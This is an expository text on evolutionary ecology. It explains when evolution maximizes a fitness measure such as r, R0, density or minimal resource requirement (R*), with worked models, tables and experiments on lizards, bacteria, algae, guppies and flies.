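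Another test uses the points of zero fitness. If s(y|x) = 0, x and y must have the same rank, so the same mutants must be able to invade both. The vertical lines through x and y on the horizontal axis should therefore have identical patterns of pluses and minuses. In the beak plot, a mutant of about 0.83 has zero fitness among residents of −0.5, but the patterns differ because a mutant of −0.7 can invade 0.83 and cannot invade −0.5.

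For a trait that varies continuously, skew symmetry and identical patterns together guarantee an optimization principle. To see why, suppose both hold but there is a cycle among trait values x < y < z, in which y can invade x, z can invade y, and x can invade z.

1. Let x′ be the last trait below y that is neutral towards x (it may be x itself). It has the same pattern as x, so z cannot invade x′.
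2. Since z can invade y, there must be a trait w between x′ and y towards which z is neutral.
3. This w has the same pattern as z, so x can invade w, and w cannot invade x.
4. Since y can invade x, there must be another trait between w and y that is neutral towards x. But x′ was supposed to be the last one.

Other orders of x, y and z lead to similar contradictions. Gyllenberg and colleagues extend the result to several traits, where a plot can't be drawn, as long as a continuous path within the trait space connects every pair of types.

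### Cycles in lizards and bacteria

Male side-blotched lizards (*Uta stansburiana*) in California have orange, blue or yellow throats, and males of each color find mates differently. Orange males dominate blue males and control large territories with many females. Yellow males defend no territory but sneak into the territories of orange males. Blue males guard their females, which works well against yellow males.

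Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, analyzed yearly counts from a natural population, starting in 1990, and from three populations that biologists founded in 1999, each with a different color most common at the start. The color frequencies cycle every four to five years.

Earlier researchers had estimated how many offspring males of each color father. Their estimates form a pure cycle in which yellow can invade orange, orange can invade blue, blue can invade yellow, and no reverse invasion succeeds. Friedman and colleagues used a broader measure, the number of sons that survive to adulthood. On this measure, the rare color that does best is still yellow among orange males, orange among blue, and blue among yellow. But the common color always does worst, so every color can invade every other. The earlier estimates violate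 transitivity and the newer ones violate antisymmetry, so both rule out an optimization principle. With constant weather and population density, the model of Friedman and colleagues would settle at about 38 percent orange, 40 percent blue and 22 percent yellow gene variants. They attribute the continuing oscillations to hot summers and changes in density, which keep shifting this balance.

Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, found only two gene variants, which contradicts Friedman and colleagues' assumption that each color has its own. All 44 orange males in their sample had two copies of an orange variant, while 42 of 45 blue males and 16 of 20 yellow males had at least one copy of a blue variant. They propose that a male with the blue variant becomes a blue guarder if he wins a territory and a yellow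 sneaker if he doesn't. Field biologists have seen some yellow males turn blue late in the season, typically when a territory became free.

If Corl and colleagues are right, the lizards inherit only two strategies, orange and a flexible blue-or-yellow one, and two heritable types cannot form a three-way cycle. But an optimization principle would still require one type to displace the other. The variants differ so much genetically that selection has probably maintained both for a long time. This suggests that each type can invade the other, so antisymmetry fails instead.

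The mechanism is clearer in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Some strains produce colicins, toxins that kill sensitive strains of *E. coli*. The sensitive strain outgrows a resistant strain, because resistance slows growth. The resistant strain outgrows the producer, because making the toxin slows growth even more. About 3 percent of producer cells burst to release the toxin, according to *Chemical warfare and survival strategies in bacterial range expansions*. *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains* confirms this order with growth measurements in three nutrient media, where the sensitive strain always grew fastest and the producer slowest. *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions* describes an engineered cycle of three strains, each of which makes a different toxin and is immune to the toxin of the strain it attacks.

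Whether a rare producer can invade a sensitive population depends on how well the cells mix. On a surface, the toxin stays near the cells that released it and clears space for their relatives. In a well-mixed liquid, other strains share the benefit, and the review *Spatial structure* notes that producers rarely thrive there at low density. Common producers can still kill rare sensitive cells, so in the liquid each strain may keep the other out when it is common. If so, antisymmetry fails in the liquid. On a surface, transitivity fails instead. Mixing also affects how many strains survive. *Multi-strategy evolutionary games* describes an experiment in which producer, sensitive and resistant strains all persisted when cells interacted only locally, but a single strain took over when they mixed widely.

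### A definition of frequency independence

Biologists call selection frequency-dependent when a type's success depends on how common each type is. In the strict sense used in population genetics, selection is *frequency-independent* when the ratios between the fitnesses of different types never change. This happens if crowding reduces every type's reproduction by the same factor, but most life histories are more complicated.

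Mikko Heino, Hans Metz and Veijo Kaitala therefore proposed broader definitions in 1998, which Metz and Geritz summarize. Frequency dependence is trivial under these definitions if the environment affects fitness through a single variable, weak if it does so through several, and strong if, in addition, being rare is an advantage. Metz and Geritz replaced this scheme in 2016 with a definition that uses only the signs of invasion fitness. They call a model frequency-independent if the signs are antisymmetric and transitive, that is, if an optimization principle exists. The table compares the definitions.

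| Effect of the environment | 1998 definition | 2016 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding reduces every type's reproduction by the same factor | Frequency-independent | Frequency-independent |
| One variable determines fitness, and a rise in it benefits every type | Trivially frequency-dependent | Frequency-independent |
| One variable determines fitness, but what benefits some types harms others, and a cycle results | Trivially frequency-dependent | Frequency-dependent |
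| Two variables determine fitness, but its sign depends only on their ratio, and a rise in the ratio benefits every type | Weakly frequency-dependent | Frequency-independent |

The new definition avoids two problems with the 1998 scheme. First, that scheme can classify rock-paper-scissors cycles as trivially frequency-dependent, although ecologists regard them as a clear sign of frequency dependence. Second, its classification depends on how one measures fitness. The previous section's model in which the environment multiplies births by u and deaths by v is weakly frequency-dependent under r but trivially so under ln R0, even though the two measures have the same sign.

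However, a model can now count as "frequency-independent" even if fitness changes, as long as the ranking of types does not. In the boom-and-bust model, for example, the fitness of type A is −1.61 among B and −2.42 among C, but the ranking never changes. Metz and Geritz accept that their concept is not comparable to the one in population genetics. Fitness in population genetics describes every stage of a gene's spread, while invasion fitness describes only the beginning and the end.

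### When the ranking is only approximate

Because realistic models almost never have an exact ranking, Metz and Geritz also ask what remains true when a model comes close to one. If an optimization principle exists, one can write invasion fitness as

s(Y|X) = f(Y, X) [ψ(Y) − ψ(X)],

where f is always positive. They call a model *weakly frequency-dependent*, in a new sense of the term, if its invasion fitness is close to a function of this form, and if the slopes and curvatures are close as well.

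The beak model is an example when σ, the range of beak sizes over which birds compete, is large. If all birds competed equally whatever their beak size, invasion fitness would be [K(y) − K(x)]/K(y), so the population density K would be an optimization principle. With σ = 5, the model comes close to this, except near the extreme beak sizes. The second line of zero fitness then crosses the diagonal with a slope of about −1.04 instead of −1, so two beak sizes on opposite sides of zero can coexist, but only if their distances from zero differ by less than about 4 percent. For example, −0.30 and 0.30 coexist, while −0.30 displaces 0.32. With σ = 1, beak sizes near zero can coexist even if one is almost three times as far from zero as the other.

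Metz and Geritz prove that much of what holds under an exact ranking still holds if the departure from it is small enough. They assume that ψ is smooth and has finitely many peaks and other level points, all of different heights and none of them flat to second order. Away from singular strategies, the selection gradient then points almost exactly in the direction of ψ's steepest increase. A population of one type evolves towards traits that lie near the peaks of ψ, and mutants with small effects cannot invade once it reaches them.

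Unlike in the exact case, some types can coexist, but no coexisting combination is an endpoint of evolution. Further mutations almost surely return the population to a single type. In the beak model with σ = 5, two coexisting types both evolve towards zero until a mutant displaces them.

Metz and Geritz do not give a general figure for how small the departure must be. In the beak model, coexistence is no longer temporary at σ = 0.5, where x = 0 is a fitness minimum and coexisting types on either side of it evolve apart.

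## Growth rate or lifetime reproduction: what life-history evolution maximizes

Biologists who study life histories usually maximize either r (the growth rate) or R0 (lifetime reproduction). Either way, they tend to assume fixed birth and death rates, as if the organisms lived in one unchanging environment.

The two measures can rank types differently. Of the two types compared in the first section, the slow one (birth rate 0.2, death rate 0.1) has the higher R0, and the fast one (birth rate 0.6, death rate 0.4) has the higher r.

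Whether evolution maximizes r or R0 depends on how crowding acts, even in populations that have stopped growing. Mylius and Diekmann (1995) found this in *On Evolutionarily Stable Life Histories*, which looks only at populations in a steady state. Suppose crowding adds the same death rate to both types. The slow type stops growing when the extra death rate reaches 0.1, but the fast type keeps growing until it reaches 0.2, and by then the slow type is dying out. Now suppose crowding multiplies both birth rates by the same fraction. The fast type stops growing when the fraction falls to 2/3 and the slow type only when it falls to 1/2, so the slow type wins. The population ends up constant in both cases, so zero growth does not determine which measure is right, contrary to the common rule of thumb that R0 applies once a population has stopped growing.

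### When r is right and when R0 is right

The case of an extra death rate is easy to derive for any life history. Let Λ₀(a) be the average rate at which an individual produces offspring at age a in an uncrowded environment, counting the dead as producing none. If crowding adds a death rate m at every age, only a fraction e^(−ma) of those who would have reached age a still do so. The equation that defines r then becomes

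∫ e^(−(r+m)a) Λ₀(a) da = 1.

This is the uncrowded equation with r + m in place of r. If r₀ is the uncrowded growth rate, it follows that

r(X, E) = r₀(X) − m(E).

The type with the highest r₀ can survive the highest extra death rate, so evolution maximizes r₀. This growth rate matters even though the population is not growing, because a death rate that applies at every age discounts late births exactly as population growth would.

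R0 is right if crowding multiplies the R0 of every type by the same factor:

R0(X, E) = φ(E) R0(X, E₀), where E₀ is the uncrowded environment.

The type with the highest uncrowded R0 can then persist under the smallest factor. *The Importance of Population Growth and Regulation in Human Life History Evolution* (Baldini, 2015) describes the simplest ways this can happen. Crowding may reduce fertility by the same factor for all strategies and all reproductive ages, reduce everyone's chance of reaching reproductive age by a common factor, or do both.

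Metz and colleagues give a more general method, which works because R0 is the product of the chances of surviving each juvenile stage and the expected reproduction of an adult. If the trait and the environment affect different factors in this product, the environment's part can be factored out as φ(E).

An example from Baldini shows why the timing of reproduction matters. Individuals of two strategies live for two seasons and produce two offspring each, so R0 is 2 for both. Those of strategy A produce one offspring in each season, and those of strategy B produce both in the second. If each strategy starts with one newborn and nothing limits growth, after ten seasons there are 144 individuals of A and 32 of B, because the offspring of A start reproducing sooner. If crowding reduces fertility by a common factor, the strategies tie, since both stop growing when fertility has halved. But if crowding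 reduces survival equally in each season, A stops growing only when survival falls to about 0.62 per season. At that level an individual of B leaves an average of 0.76 offspring, so B declines.

Baldini argues that anthropologists have overlooked these conditions. Eric Charnov, whose models many of them use, described R0 as a fitness measure for populations that are not growing. That is wrong in general, although Charnov's own models often assume that crowding reduces survival to reproductive age by a common factor, in which case R0 is right. Others have used R0 without making that assumption. An influential model by Kaplan and colleagues, meant to explain why humans mature late and live long, maximizes R0 without specifying how crowding acts. It predicts, for example, that unavoidable dangers lead to earlier maturity and less investment in survival. Baldini kept the model's stated assumptions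 but reanalyzed it with different kinds of crowding, and found that its conclusions did not hold.

### The exact conditions

The two derivations show that certain kinds of crowding are sufficient. Metz and colleagues also worked out what is necessary. Choose any reference environment E₀. The growth rate measured there, r(X, E₀), is an optimization principle exactly when some function α, which rises with its first argument, gives the right sign in every other environment E:

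sign α(r(X, E₀), E) = sign r(X, E).

This is the general theorem's trait condition with r(X, E₀) as ψ. The condition for R0 is the same, with ln R0 in place of r.

A measure can satisfy this condition in one reference environment and fail it in another. Suppose types differ only in their pace of life, x, with a death rate of x and an uncrowded birth rate of x². Crowding multiplies births by u. R0 is then ux, so the type with the faster pace always wins. In the uncrowded environment, r ranks the types correctly, with values of 2 for x = 2 and 6 for x = 3. But in a crowded environment with u = 0.1, the values are −1.6 and −2.1, so a biologist who measured r there would wrongly predict that the slower type wins.

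Metz and colleagues therefore say that evolution *just maximizes r* if r(X, E₀) is an optimization principle whichever environment one chooses as E₀. This is so if and only if

r(X, E) = α(r(X, E₀), E),

where α again increases in its first argument. Likewise, evolution *just maximizes R0* if and only if

ln R0(X, E) = α(ln R0(X, E₀), E).

These equations concern the values of r and ln R0, not just their signs, so the types must keep the same order in every environment, even those where all of them decline. Adding the same death rate to every type preserves the order of r because it lowers every r by the same amount. Multiplying every R0 by a common factor preserves the order of R0. In the pace-of-life example, evolution just maximizes R0 but does not just maximize r. Metz and colleagues expect cases where evolution just maximizes r or just maximizes R0 to be considerably rarer than cases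 with an optimization principle of some kind, partly because r and R0 require a constant environment.

### Six ways for crowding to act

How much difference does the form of crowding make? Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *Even in the Odd Cases When Evolution Optimises*, answered with a model in which only the age at maturity, T, evolves. Adults that matured later have a higher birth rate, T − 1. Juveniles die at a rate μJ and adults at a rate μA, so

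R0 = (T − 1) e^(−μJ T) / μA.

The exponential is the chance of surviving to maturity, and 1/μA is the average length of adult life. In the calculations below, both death rates are 0.25 without crowding.

The model has six versions, which differ only in what crowding does. In the table, "inherited T" is the age when the winning type would mature without crowding, and "observed T" is the age when it matures in the crowded population it produces.

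| Rule | Effect of crowding | Evolution maximizes | Inherited T | Observed T | State of the crowded population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raises all death rates equally | r | 3.09 | 3.09 | Both death rates are 0.48 |
| 2 | Raises the adult death rate | R0 | 5 | 5 | Adult death rate is 1.15 |
| 3 | Divides the birth rate | R0 | 5 | 5 | Birth rate is 0.87 instead of 4 |
| 4 | Adds a fixed delay before maturity | R0 | 5 | 11.1 | The delay is 6.1 |
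| 5 | Stretches development by a factor | ln[(T − 1)/μA]/T | 2.39 | 6.87 | The factor is 2.87 |
| 6 | Raises the juvenile death rate | ln[(T − 1)/μA]/T | 2.39 | 2.39 | Juvenile death rate is 0.72 |

Under rules 2, 3 and 4, crowding multiplies R0 by the same factor for every T. For example, a delay of length g multiplies R0 by e^(−0.25g), the chance of surviving the delay. Evolution therefore maximizes the uncrowded R0. Setting the derivative of ln(T − 1) − 0.25T to zero gives 1/(T − 1) = 0.25, so T is 5.

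Under rule 1, evolution maximizes r, which in this model is the solution of

(T − 1) e^(−(r + μJ)T) = r + μA.

At the maximum, r + μJ = 1/(T − 1). With both death rates at 0.25, the two equations give T = 3.09 and r = 0.23. The population stops growing when crowding has raised both death rates by 0.23.

Rule 6 calls for the general method from the theorem, which is to find the harshest environment in which each type breaks even. Setting R0 to 1 and solving for the juvenile death rate gives

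μJ = ln[(T − 1)/μA] / T.

The type that can tolerate the highest juvenile death rate wins. The highest tolerable rate is 0.72, at T = 2.39, and this quantity is neither r nor R0. Rule 5 leads to the same formula, because lengthening development by some factor reduces survival to maturity as much as multiplying the juvenile death rate by that factor.

All six results follow from one trade-off. An individual that waits slightly longer to mature, by an amount h, raises its birth rate by a fraction h/(T − 1) and lowers its chance of reaching maturity by a fraction μJ h. The gain and the loss balance at

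T = 1 + 1/μJ,

where μJ is the death rate that juveniles experience in the crowded population. A rate of 0.25 gives 5, a rate of 0.48 gives 3.09, and a rate of 0.72 gives 2.39. (Under rule 5, juveniles still die at a rate of 0.25, but crowding turns each unit of waiting into 2.87 units, so the cost per unit is again 0.72.) Crowding leads to earlier maturity only if it makes waiting more dangerous.

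A biologist who uses the wrong principle will predict a life history that others can invade. Suppose crowding raises all death rates equally, and residents mature at 5, the age that maximizes uncrowded R0. Their death rates settle at 0.44. At those rates, a mutant that matures at 3.09 has an R0 of 1.21, so it invades. If crowding reduces births instead, a mutant that matures at 5 has an R0 of 1.19 among residents that mature at 3.09, so it invades them.

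As the first section explained, the winning type maximizes both r and R0 in the environment it has produced. Avila and Lehmann, in *Life history evolution and uninvadable mortality schedules*, use this condition to study how sharing food between generations affects human life histories. They look for a life history that has the highest R0 of any life history when it is the resident. This method works for many forms of crowding as long as the environment is constant, but it does not supply a fixed function to maximize.

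### One principle, opposite patterns

Biologists often test life-history theory by comparing populations, for example to see whether animals mature earlier where more adults die. Metz and colleagues used the six rules to find out what such a comparison would show. The next table gives the observed values for two populations with uncrowded adult death rates of 0.25 and 0.5. The uncrowded juvenile death rate is 0.25 in both.

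| Rule | Observed adult death rate | Observed T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 and 0.64 | 3.09 and 3.57 |
| 2 | 1.15 and 1.15 | 5 and 5 |
| 3 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 5 and 5 |
| 4 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 11.1 and 8.3 |
| 5 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 6.87 and 5.85 |
| 6 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 2.39 and 3.16 |

Rules 5 and 6 have the same optimization principle but predict opposite changes in age at maturity when the adult death rate rises. A higher adult death rate makes the population less crowded. Under rule 6, this lowers the juvenile death rate from 0.72 to 0.46, so later maturity evolves. Under rule 5, the inherited T increases by the same amount, from 2.39 to 3.16, but crowding now multiplies development time by only 1.85 instead of 2.87. This more than cancels the increase in T, so the animals mature earlier.

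Under rule 5, animals from the population with more adult deaths would therefore mature later than those from the other population if raised in the laboratory without crowding, even though they mature earlier in the wild.

The rules that share R0 also make different predictions about T. T falls with adult mortality under rule 4 and is constant under rule 3. Under rule 2, T has no relationship with initial adult mortality, because crowding brings adult mortality to 1.15 whatever its initial value. Rules 1 and 6 have different optimization principles, but both predict that T rises with adult mortality. Metz and colleagues conclude that an optimization principle is useful for calculation but generally has no further biological meaning.

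Metz and colleagues use the model only to prove that the form of crowding can have large effects. It does not realistically describe any species. Comparing populations in this way also assumes that traits other than age at maturity (T) have stayed the same, which Metz and colleagues can justify only by supposing that T evolves faster than those traits. They also complain that later authors cite Mylius and Diekmann's 1995 paper mainly for its techniques for building models with an optimization principle, and much less for its warning that such models are exceptional.

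### What the shape of the life cycle implies

The maturation model has only two stages. In *What life cycle graphs can tell about the evolution of life histories*, Rueffler, Metz and Van Dooren (2012) ask which features of longer life cycles produce an optimization principle. They draw a life cycle as a set of states, such as seed or flowering plant, connected by arrows for survival and reproduction from one year to the next. A *loop* is a path that leads from a state back to itself without visiting any other state twice, and its value is the product of the rates along it. If every pair of loops shares a state, the sum of all loop values, minus 1, has the same sign as invasion fitness, at least for mutants close to the resident. If some loops share no state, the formula also includes products of loop values.

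One of their examples is a plant with a seed bank. Each year a seed stays dormant with probability d or becomes a young plant with probability g. A young plant survives to flower with probability y, and a flowering plant produces F surviving seeds on average over the rest of its life. The fitness proxy is d + gyF − 1, which is positive when

F × gy/(1 − d) > 1.

If d, g and y evolve and crowding affects only F, then gy/(1 − d) is an optimization principle. Suppose one type has d = 0.8 and g = 0.1, another has d = 0.5 and g = 0.2, and y is 0.5 for both. The first type, which is more dormant, needs 4 seeds per plant to replace itself and the second needs 5, so the first outcompetes the second.

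If seed predators also respond to the plants and halve the chance of surviving a year of dormancy, the more dormant type needs 12 seeds per plant and the other only 7.5. The ranking of the two types therefore depends on how common the predators are, and gy/(1 − d) is no longer an optimization principle.

Rueffler and colleagues prove that selection can be frequency-dependent, in the sense that no optimization principle exists, only if all of the following hold:

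- Crowding acts through at least two environmental variables.
- At least two loops contain evolving traits.
- At least two loops contain rates that crowding affects.

The plant with seed predators meets all three conditions, since dormancy and reproduction are separate routes back to the seed state and both traits and the environment affect each route. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. For example, evolution still maximizes the population growth rate if crowding multiplies every rate in the life cycle by the same factor. Evolution can also still maximize R0 in a life cycle with complicated loops if the cycle has bottlenecks, which are states that every individual must pass through. If traits matter only on one side of the bottlenecks and crowding only on the other, R0 is the product of a trait factor and an environment factor.

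Loops also help predict whether evolution leads to a compromise or an extreme. Rates in the same loop multiply, so an even split tends to do best. If two survival rates must add up to 1, their product is 0.25 for an even split but only 0.09 for a split of 0.9 and 0.1. Rates in separate loops tend to favor an extreme. Suppose juveniles can stay juveniles for another year and adults can survive as adults. The population can grow if reproduction times maturation exceeds the product of the chances of leaving each state. If the two chances of staying must add up to 0.8, this product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for an even split and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 if one state gets everything. An extreme type can therefore persist with less reproduction.

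These results cover many life cycles but leave out some kinds of competition. Rueffler and colleagues assume that the population settles at an equilibrium and that crowding multiplies each rate by a factor that does not depend on the mutant's own traits. The second assumption excludes the beak model, in which the strength of competition depends on how much the mutant's beak differs from the resident's.

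### Experiments

The best-known attempt to link crowding to life histories is the theory of r- and K-selection, which became popular around 1970. It contrasts species that evolve under uncrowded conditions and reproduce fast with species that evolve near the carrying capacity, K, and compete well. Kokko and López-Sepulcre (2007) write in *The ecogenetic link between demography and evolution* that the theory has proved very hard to test, mainly because its early verbal predictions were not logically sound. One problem is that K results from how individuals with certain traits affect one another, rather than being a trait of an individual.

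Still, experiments have shown that crowding changes which types do best. In 1981, Laurence Mueller and Francisco Ayala reported on fruit flies (*Drosophila melanogaster*) that they had kept at either low or high density for eight generations. When they measured population growth at both densities, each set of populations grew faster than the other at the density it had been kept at. Evolution in the crowded populations therefore did not maximize the uncrowded growth rate. Some other optimization principle could still exist, because the theorem depends only on the harshest environment in which each type breaks even, and the types' ranking by growth rate may differ in milder ones.

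Kokko and López-Sepulcre describe an experiment in which evolution changed the population's density. Bull and colleagues (2006) grew viruses that infect bacteria in a vessel with a constant inflow of new hosts, so the viruses could not use up the supply. At first the viruses were poorly adapted and rare, and a virus that entered a cell usually had it to itself. Selection led to faster multiplication, and the viruses became so common that several often infected the same cell. Success then depended on competition within the cell, and the types that had multiplied fastest at low density were outcompeted. Some viruses could block later arrivals, for example, and some defective particles reproduced by exploiting the genomes of others.

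In a famous field experiment on age at maturity, David Reznick, Heather Bryga and John Endler studied guppies in Trinidad that had been moved from a site where predators eat mainly adults to one where the predator eats mainly juveniles. They reported in 1990 that after 11 years, or 30 to 60 generations, the descendants matured later and at a larger size. Rules 4 and 5 of the maturation model both link lower adult mortality to later maturity. But the experiment cannot show which rule applies to guppies, because the move also changed juvenile mortality and the researchers did not control density.

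Kokko and López-Sepulcre observe that most studies examine either how population dynamics affect evolution or how evolution affects population dynamics, but not both. To test whether evolution maximizes r or R0, researchers would need to control the stage of life at which crowding acts. They could hold one set of populations constant by removing animals of all ages at the same rate, and another by destroying a share of the eggs. The first treatment should select for a higher r and the second for a higher R0. In the maturation model, this difference alone raises the age at maturity from 3.09 to 5.

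## Resource competition and the type that tolerates the worst environment

For microbes that compete for a single nutrient, the quality of the environment is a concentration that biologists can measure. They usually study this competition in a *chemostat*, a stirred vessel with a constant inflow of fresh medium and an equal outflow that carries cells away. If the flow replaces the liquid at a rate D, cells disappear at that rate too. How fast they grow depends on the nutrient concentration R and on two traits: the maximum growth rate, m, and the concentration at which a type grows at half that rate, K. The fitness of a type is then

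ρ(X, E) = mR/(K + R) − D.

Setting this to zero gives the concentration at which the type breaks even:

R* = KD/(m − D).

A resident population grows until it lowers the nutrient to its R*. (If m is below D, or if the inflow contains less nutrient than R*, the type washes out.) A mutant with a lower R* can still grow at this concentration, so it spreads, lowers the nutrient further and starves the resident. The type with the lowest R* therefore displaces all others. The ecologist David Tilman built a general theory of competition on this rule in the early 1980s.

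In the theorem's terms, R can serve as φ(E), because more nutrient helps every type, and −R* can serve as ψ(X). For a mutant Y among residents X, the sum ψ + φ is R*(X) − R*(Y), which is positive exactly when the mutant can invade. Evolution maximizes −R* and minimizes the nutrient concentration, which is one of the pairs of principles the theorem guarantees.

The exact growth formula does not matter, as long as more nutrient means faster growth. *A numerical approach to determine mutant invasion fitness and evolutionary singular strategies* (Fritsch, Campillo and Ovaskainen, 2018) models a chemostat where cells differ in size and can evolve both the minimum size at which they divide and how evenly they split. Even in this model, residents affect a rare mutant only through the nutrient concentration they leave.

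### The winner can depend on the flow rate

Suppose type A has m = 1 and K = 1, and type B has m = 0.6 and K = 0.3. A grows faster when the nutrient is plentiful and B when it is scarce. The table compares them at two flow rates.

| | D = 0.25 | D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| R* of A | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| R* of B | 0.21 | 1.5 |
| Fitness of a rare A among B | −0.07 | 0.10 |
| Fitness of a rare B among A | 0.07 | −0.04 |
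| Winner | B | A |

The two types grow equally fast, at a rate of 0.43, when R is 0.75. B therefore wins if D is below 0.43, and A wins if D is above 0.43. An optimization principle exists at every flow rate, but the ranking of the types at one flow rate may not hold at another.

This does not contradict the theorem, because the experimenter sets D and the microbes cannot change it. If the microbes could change D, for example because predators multiplied when prey was common, the environment would have a second variable. A might then do better than B where predators were common and worse where they were rare, as with the dormant seeds of the previous section.

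The flow rate matters for real bacteria too. *Effect of the dilution rate on microbial competition* applies the same rule to *Nitrobacter* and *Nitrospira*, which both live on nitrite. *Nitrobacter* grows faster and *Nitrospira* copes better when nitrite is scarce, but *Nitrobacter* can outcompete *Nitrospira* even at low nitrite concentrations if the flow is fast enough.

### Tests in the laboratory and outdoors

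In a classic test published in 1980, Hansen and Hubbell had *Escherichia coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* compete for the amino acid tryptophan. *Determination of phage load and administration time in simulated occurrences* reports their measurements. With unlimited tryptophan, *P. aeruginosa* grew slightly faster, at 0.91 per hour against 0.81 for *E. coli*. At 0.1 milligrams per liter, *P. aeruginosa* grew at only 0.22 per hour and *E. coli* at 0.79. These figures imply that at low flow rates the R* of *E. coli* is about 90 times lower than that of *P. aeruginosa*. *P. aeruginosa* initially outnumbered *E. coli* by more than 200 to 1, but *E. coli* eliminated it in about 60 hours.

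Miller and colleagues (2005) searched 1,333 papers that cited Tilman's work and found eight experimental papers that supported the R* rule and five that did not. Wilson, Spijkerman and Huisman (2007), in *Is There Really Insufficient Support for Tilman's R∗ Concept?*, reread the same 13 papers and concluded that 12 supported the rule and the other did not meet the conditions for a proper test. Miller, Burns and colleagues (2007) replied in *Evaluating support for the resource-ratio hypothesis*. They agreed that most well-conducted experiments support Tilman's wider theory, but stressed that few papers contained well-designed tests and that most of these tests used freshwater algae and plants in laboratories or small artificial ecosystems. The evidence is therefore good for microbes under controlled conditions but limited elsewhere.

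Gallego and Narwani (2022), in *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities*, tested the rule outdoors. They filled 16 tubs with lake water, kept nitrogen, phosphorus or light scarce in most of them for ten weeks, and measured R* in the laboratory for seven of the algal species. Species with a lower R* tended to become more common, but R* explained only about 22 percent of the variation. Two species accounted for most of that, one with low requirements for all three resources and one with high requirements. Weather and weekly additions of nutrients kept changing the conditions, so the tubs never had the steady environment the rule assumes.

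### Does evolution lower R*?

Most of these experiments let existing species compete, but the pessimization principle also predicts that new mutations should lower R* within a species. In *The evolution of competitive ability for essential resources*, Bernhardt, Kratina and colleagues (2020) tested this with the green alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*. They started 35 chemostats from five ancestral populations and ran them for about 285 generations under seven conditions, including shortages of phosphorus, nitrogen and light. They then measured how fast ancestors and descendants grew at ten levels of each resource and calculated R* from the growth curves.

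| Scarce resource | Change in R* for that resource in five populations |
|---|---|
| Phosphorus | Fell in all five, by 43 to 85 percent |
| Nitrogen | Fell in two (by 14 and 34 percent), did not change in two, rose in one (by 47 percent) |
| Light | Did not change in three, rose in two (by 12 and 28 percent) |

The phosphorus result matches the principle's prediction. Bernhardt and colleagues suggest that the ancestors may already have been close to the best possible values for nitrogen and light. That would explain why R* did not change in some populations, but not why it rose in others. In the model, a mutant with a higher R* cannot spread, so either something other than the scarce resource affected success in those chemostats, or the three-day growth tests did not measure everything that affected it.

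Gallego and Narwani found a similar exception in *Desmodesmus armatus*, the alga that took over most of their tubs. Over about 70 generations, its R* for light fell where light was scarce, and its R* for nitrogen fell where nitrogen was scarce. But its R* for phosphorus rose where phosphorus was scarce. Those cells contained more phosphorus relative to carbon, and the researchers propose that selection favored storing phosphorus. The usual growth formula ignores storage, so it can give a misleading R* for such cells. However, Gallego and Narwani compared very few strains from each treatment, so the evidence that R* evolved, whether down or up, is weak.

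### When evolution maximizes density

Evolution maximizes population density if crowding harms every type and nothing else in the environment responds to the population. The type that can tolerate the most crowding wins, just as the type that can tolerate the greatest scarcity wins in a chemostat.

Rohr and Loeuille (2022), in *Effects of evolution on niche displacement and emergent population properties*, examine how far this result extends. They use the Lotka–Volterra model, in which each competitor lowers a type's growth rate by α, and ask whether evolution maximizes a population's uncrowded growth rate r, its density or its *resilience* (how fast it returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance). The answer depends on what the trait affects. In the table, N(x) is the density at which a resident x settles.

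| What the trait affects | Fitness of a rare y among x | What evolution maximizes |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | r(y) − αN(x) | Growth rate, density and resilience |
| Growth rate and sensitivity to crowding | r(y) − α(y)N(x) | Density |
| Growth rate, sensitivity c and harm to others h | r(y) − c(y)h(x)N(x) | Density times harm, h(x)N(x) |
| Growth rate and competition that depends on the pair | r(y) − α(y, x)N(x) | None of these, in general |

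In the second case, a resident stops growing at N(x) = r(x)/α(x), so the mutant's fitness equals α(y)[N(y) − N(x)]. This is positive exactly when the mutant can reach a higher density than the resident. For example, a type with r = 1 and α = 0.01 settles at a density of 100, and a type with r = 0.6 and α = 0.005 settles at 120. The second type replaces the first, although it grows more slowly. Resilience in this model equals r, so the new population is larger but recovers more slowly from a disturbance.

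In the third case, evolution can reduce density. Let residents have r = 1, c = 0.01 and h = 1, which gives a density of 100. A mutant with r = 1.1 and the same c does twice as much harm to everyone around it (h = 2). While it is rare, its fitness is 1.1 − 0.01 × 100 = 0.1, so it invades. After it takes over, the density falls to 55. An optimization principle still exists here, because evolution maximizes the total harm that a population can withstand.

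The fourth case includes the beak model, where birds with similar beaks compete most. Rohr and Loeuille explain the difference with a measure of *niche overlap*:

overlap = √[α(x, y)α(y, x) / (α(x, x)α(y, y))].

The overlap is 1 in the first three cases, so two types can coexist only if they match exactly. In the beak model with σ = 1, the overlap between beak sizes −0.5 and 0.5 is 0.61, and each can invade the other. Rohr and Loeuille conclude that optimization requires complete overlap between mutant and resident.

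Complete overlap is not enough, however. Suppose three types each have r = 1 and α = 1 with their own kind. If A suffers half as much from B as from its own kind, and B suffers twice as much from A as from its own kind, their overlap is 1 and A displaces B. If B has the same advantage over C, and C over A, the three types form a rock-paper-scissors cycle.

Rohr and Loeuille expect traits that affect only fecundity or survival to fit the first of these cases, and some plant defenses to fit the second. But many traits that interest ecologists, such as body size, affect competition, feeding and the risk of being eaten all at once, and they think it is unreasonable to expect optimization for these traits. They did not survey real populations, so this is a judgement based on how such traits work.

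### Adaptation that shrinks or destroys a population

Evolution can maximize density without benefiting the population, and it can minimize the nutrient without making the population efficient. An individual in the denser population still only replaces itself, and it lives in worse conditions.

A lower R* does not imply a larger population. The density in a chemostat is the amount of nutrient consumed times the number of cells made per unit of nutrient. Suppose the inflow has a nutrient concentration of 2 and D is 0.25. If type A makes 100 cells per unit and type B makes 50, A reaches a density of 167 when grown alone and B reaches 89. B still displaces A because it has the lower R*, and the nutrient it wastes is lost to both types equally.

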